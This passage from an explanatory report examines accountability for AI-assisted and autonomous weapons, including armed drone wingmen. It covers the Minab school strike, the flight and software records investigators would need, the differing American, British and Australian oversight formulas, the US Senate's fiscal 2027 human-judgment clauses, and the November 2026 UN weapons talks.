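Investigators can also reach conclusions that the public never sees. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported in November that American officials had blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir's Maven system had helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Many people were working at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

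The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is still unclear whether software proposed the school as a target, repeated an old mistake in the intelligence, or had no important part in the decision. Outlook India reported that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Minab case is a poor guide to what an armed CCA would do, and is more relevant to the lists and recommendations that reach a commander. Wood and colleagues distinguish software that advises people from weapons that select and attack targets, and warn that criticism of one may not apply to the other.

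### What an investigation needs

After the turboprop shooting, the investigators need to reconstruct what each person could see and do at the time, and a log showing "human approved target 9" would be accurate but almost no help with that.

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Original sensor readings, with their source and time | Whether the three reports were independent |
| Video of the pilot's display, with every input | What the pilot saw, and for how long |
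| All proposals, including those the pilot rejected | Whether the pilot was judging them or accepting everything |
| Permissions, limits and changes of commander | Who had authority when the CCA fired |
| Software and data versions, including local updates | Whether anyone had tested that combination |
| Calls and messages to the ground centre | Who knew about the turboprop |
| Known faults, warnings and signed approvals | Who had accepted the risk |

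Cost is a weak reason not to keep these records. Display video from a two-hour flight, at five megabits a second, would take up 4.5 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte drive could hold video from more than 200 such flights. The clocks on the fighter, CCA and ground station must agree closely. If they differ by two seconds, investigators may not be able to tell whether an order to stop came before or after the launch. The aircraft should also send the most important entries to another aircraft or the ground, because a crash could destroy the only copy.

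Local software updates will make it harder to hold someone answerable. Hayhurst and colleagues see advantages in having electronic warfare specialists near the front adjust CCA directly, without relying on vulnerable data links. This would help the aircraft respond faster to new jamming. But two CCA on one patrol might then run different software, and investigators would need to know who changed each one and what they tested afterwards.

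The Cove also proposes that a review after each AI-recommended strike record the model, its confidence, the evidence people used to check it, and any doubts about its training data. Before a strike, an operator would read out the recommendation, confidence, model and data source, and the commander would acknowledge each one. If that took ten seconds per target, it would take up the full two minutes of the turboprop raid and leave no time to think. The procedure suits slower decisions, such as approving a patrol area in advance. The proposal that a second person approve riskier strikes could be limited to contacts near civilian traffic.

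Near misses should be recorded too. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill that U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, would have the Pentagon collect cases in which a system selected a target against its commander's intent, even if nobody fired. The bill is modeled on aviation safety reporting and would let operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal. If pilots had reported three false identifications caused by double-counting, the squadron might have learned of the fault before the turboprop took off. Pilots are more likely to make such reports if the air force keeps them separate from disciplinary cases, though it can still give the flight recordings to both safety and disciplinary investigators.

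### Three countries' formulas

National policies describe the human role in different terms. The American directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Britain's military AI rules, issued in November 2024, call for "appropriate human oversight", and The Cove notes that wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 requires systems to be lawful, follow values-based principles and have proportionate controls, but sets no operational standard for a commander who receives an AI recommendation.

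An American lawyer could argue that enough judgement went into the turboprop shooting when officials designed the system and the mission commander set its limits. A British lawyer would find it harder to call two seconds of attention meaningful control, though the word "context" leaves room for argument. Under the Australian policy, lawyers would have to rely on the general law of war, which also applies to the other two countries. That law requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. None of the three formulas sets a minimum decision time or names the person who must make sure the pilot has it.

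These differences matter most when allies share equipment. An article in The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target that a partner's model has proposed with 94% confidence. A legal officer has 30 of those seconds to advise. The commander has to ask, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" A country that buys American CCA should answer that question before its pilots fly them, and its legal review should cover later software as well as the version it first bought. The article suggests a new legal review of AI decision aids when someone updates, retrains or replaces the model.

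### The Senate's human-judgment clauses

The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its fiscal 2027 defence bill, which it approved by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Most of the text comes from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts from Kelly's, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They would also ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

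The committee's version would also require ways to supervise and stop a weapon, information for its operators, and records of how it selected targets. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that this version would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law and create a central store of incident reports. These records would have helped the turboprop investigators more than the broad phrase about responsibility. The Pentagon's test office would have to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, although Liang notes that the administration had asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

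Kelly's separate bill defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability to understand a weapon's situation, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. But its duties to provide supervision, a way to intervene and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". A maker could design a weapon that leaves little room for intervention and then argue that intervention was inappropriate. The duties to inform operators and keep records lack that exception, though all of these duties apply only as far as practicable.

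Kelly's bill would also have the test office certify weapons before they enter service, and require new tests after significant software updates. The certification would cover only weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision. A CCA with a supervising pilot would probably be exempt, even if the pilot had only two seconds per target. The bill also protects the development of supervised weapons that intercept incoming threats, which is reasonable for air defence, although supervision can be nominal there too.

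Liang reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version told the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating its policy, but left more of the details to the department. The bill then stalled when the House rejected the terms for debating it, a result that became final on 13 July. The last Senate step listed in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a motion on 27 July to begin considering the committee's bill.

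The two chambers' versions, released on 8 December, still differed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on the test office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports", which may bear on the reports the office removed from its website. The committee's human-judgment clauses had not become law by then. They will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass a text that includes them and the president signs it, so a buyer should not yet count on the records they would require.

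### The UN talks in November

An international treaty could have set a common standard for allies and enemies. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to The Cove, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, but Australia was not among them. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2028.

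The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the two countries weakened the text over several days. By 2 a.m. on the final day, 21 November, the text contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. Ninety minutes later, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

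States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be legally binding. Løvold openly criticises this result, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also described the agreement as watered down, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributed the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Countries that want binding rules can keep trying to persuade both governments, or negotiate a treaty elsewhere without them. A separate treaty would probably be quicker, but it would not bind the United States, which has the largest published CCA programme.
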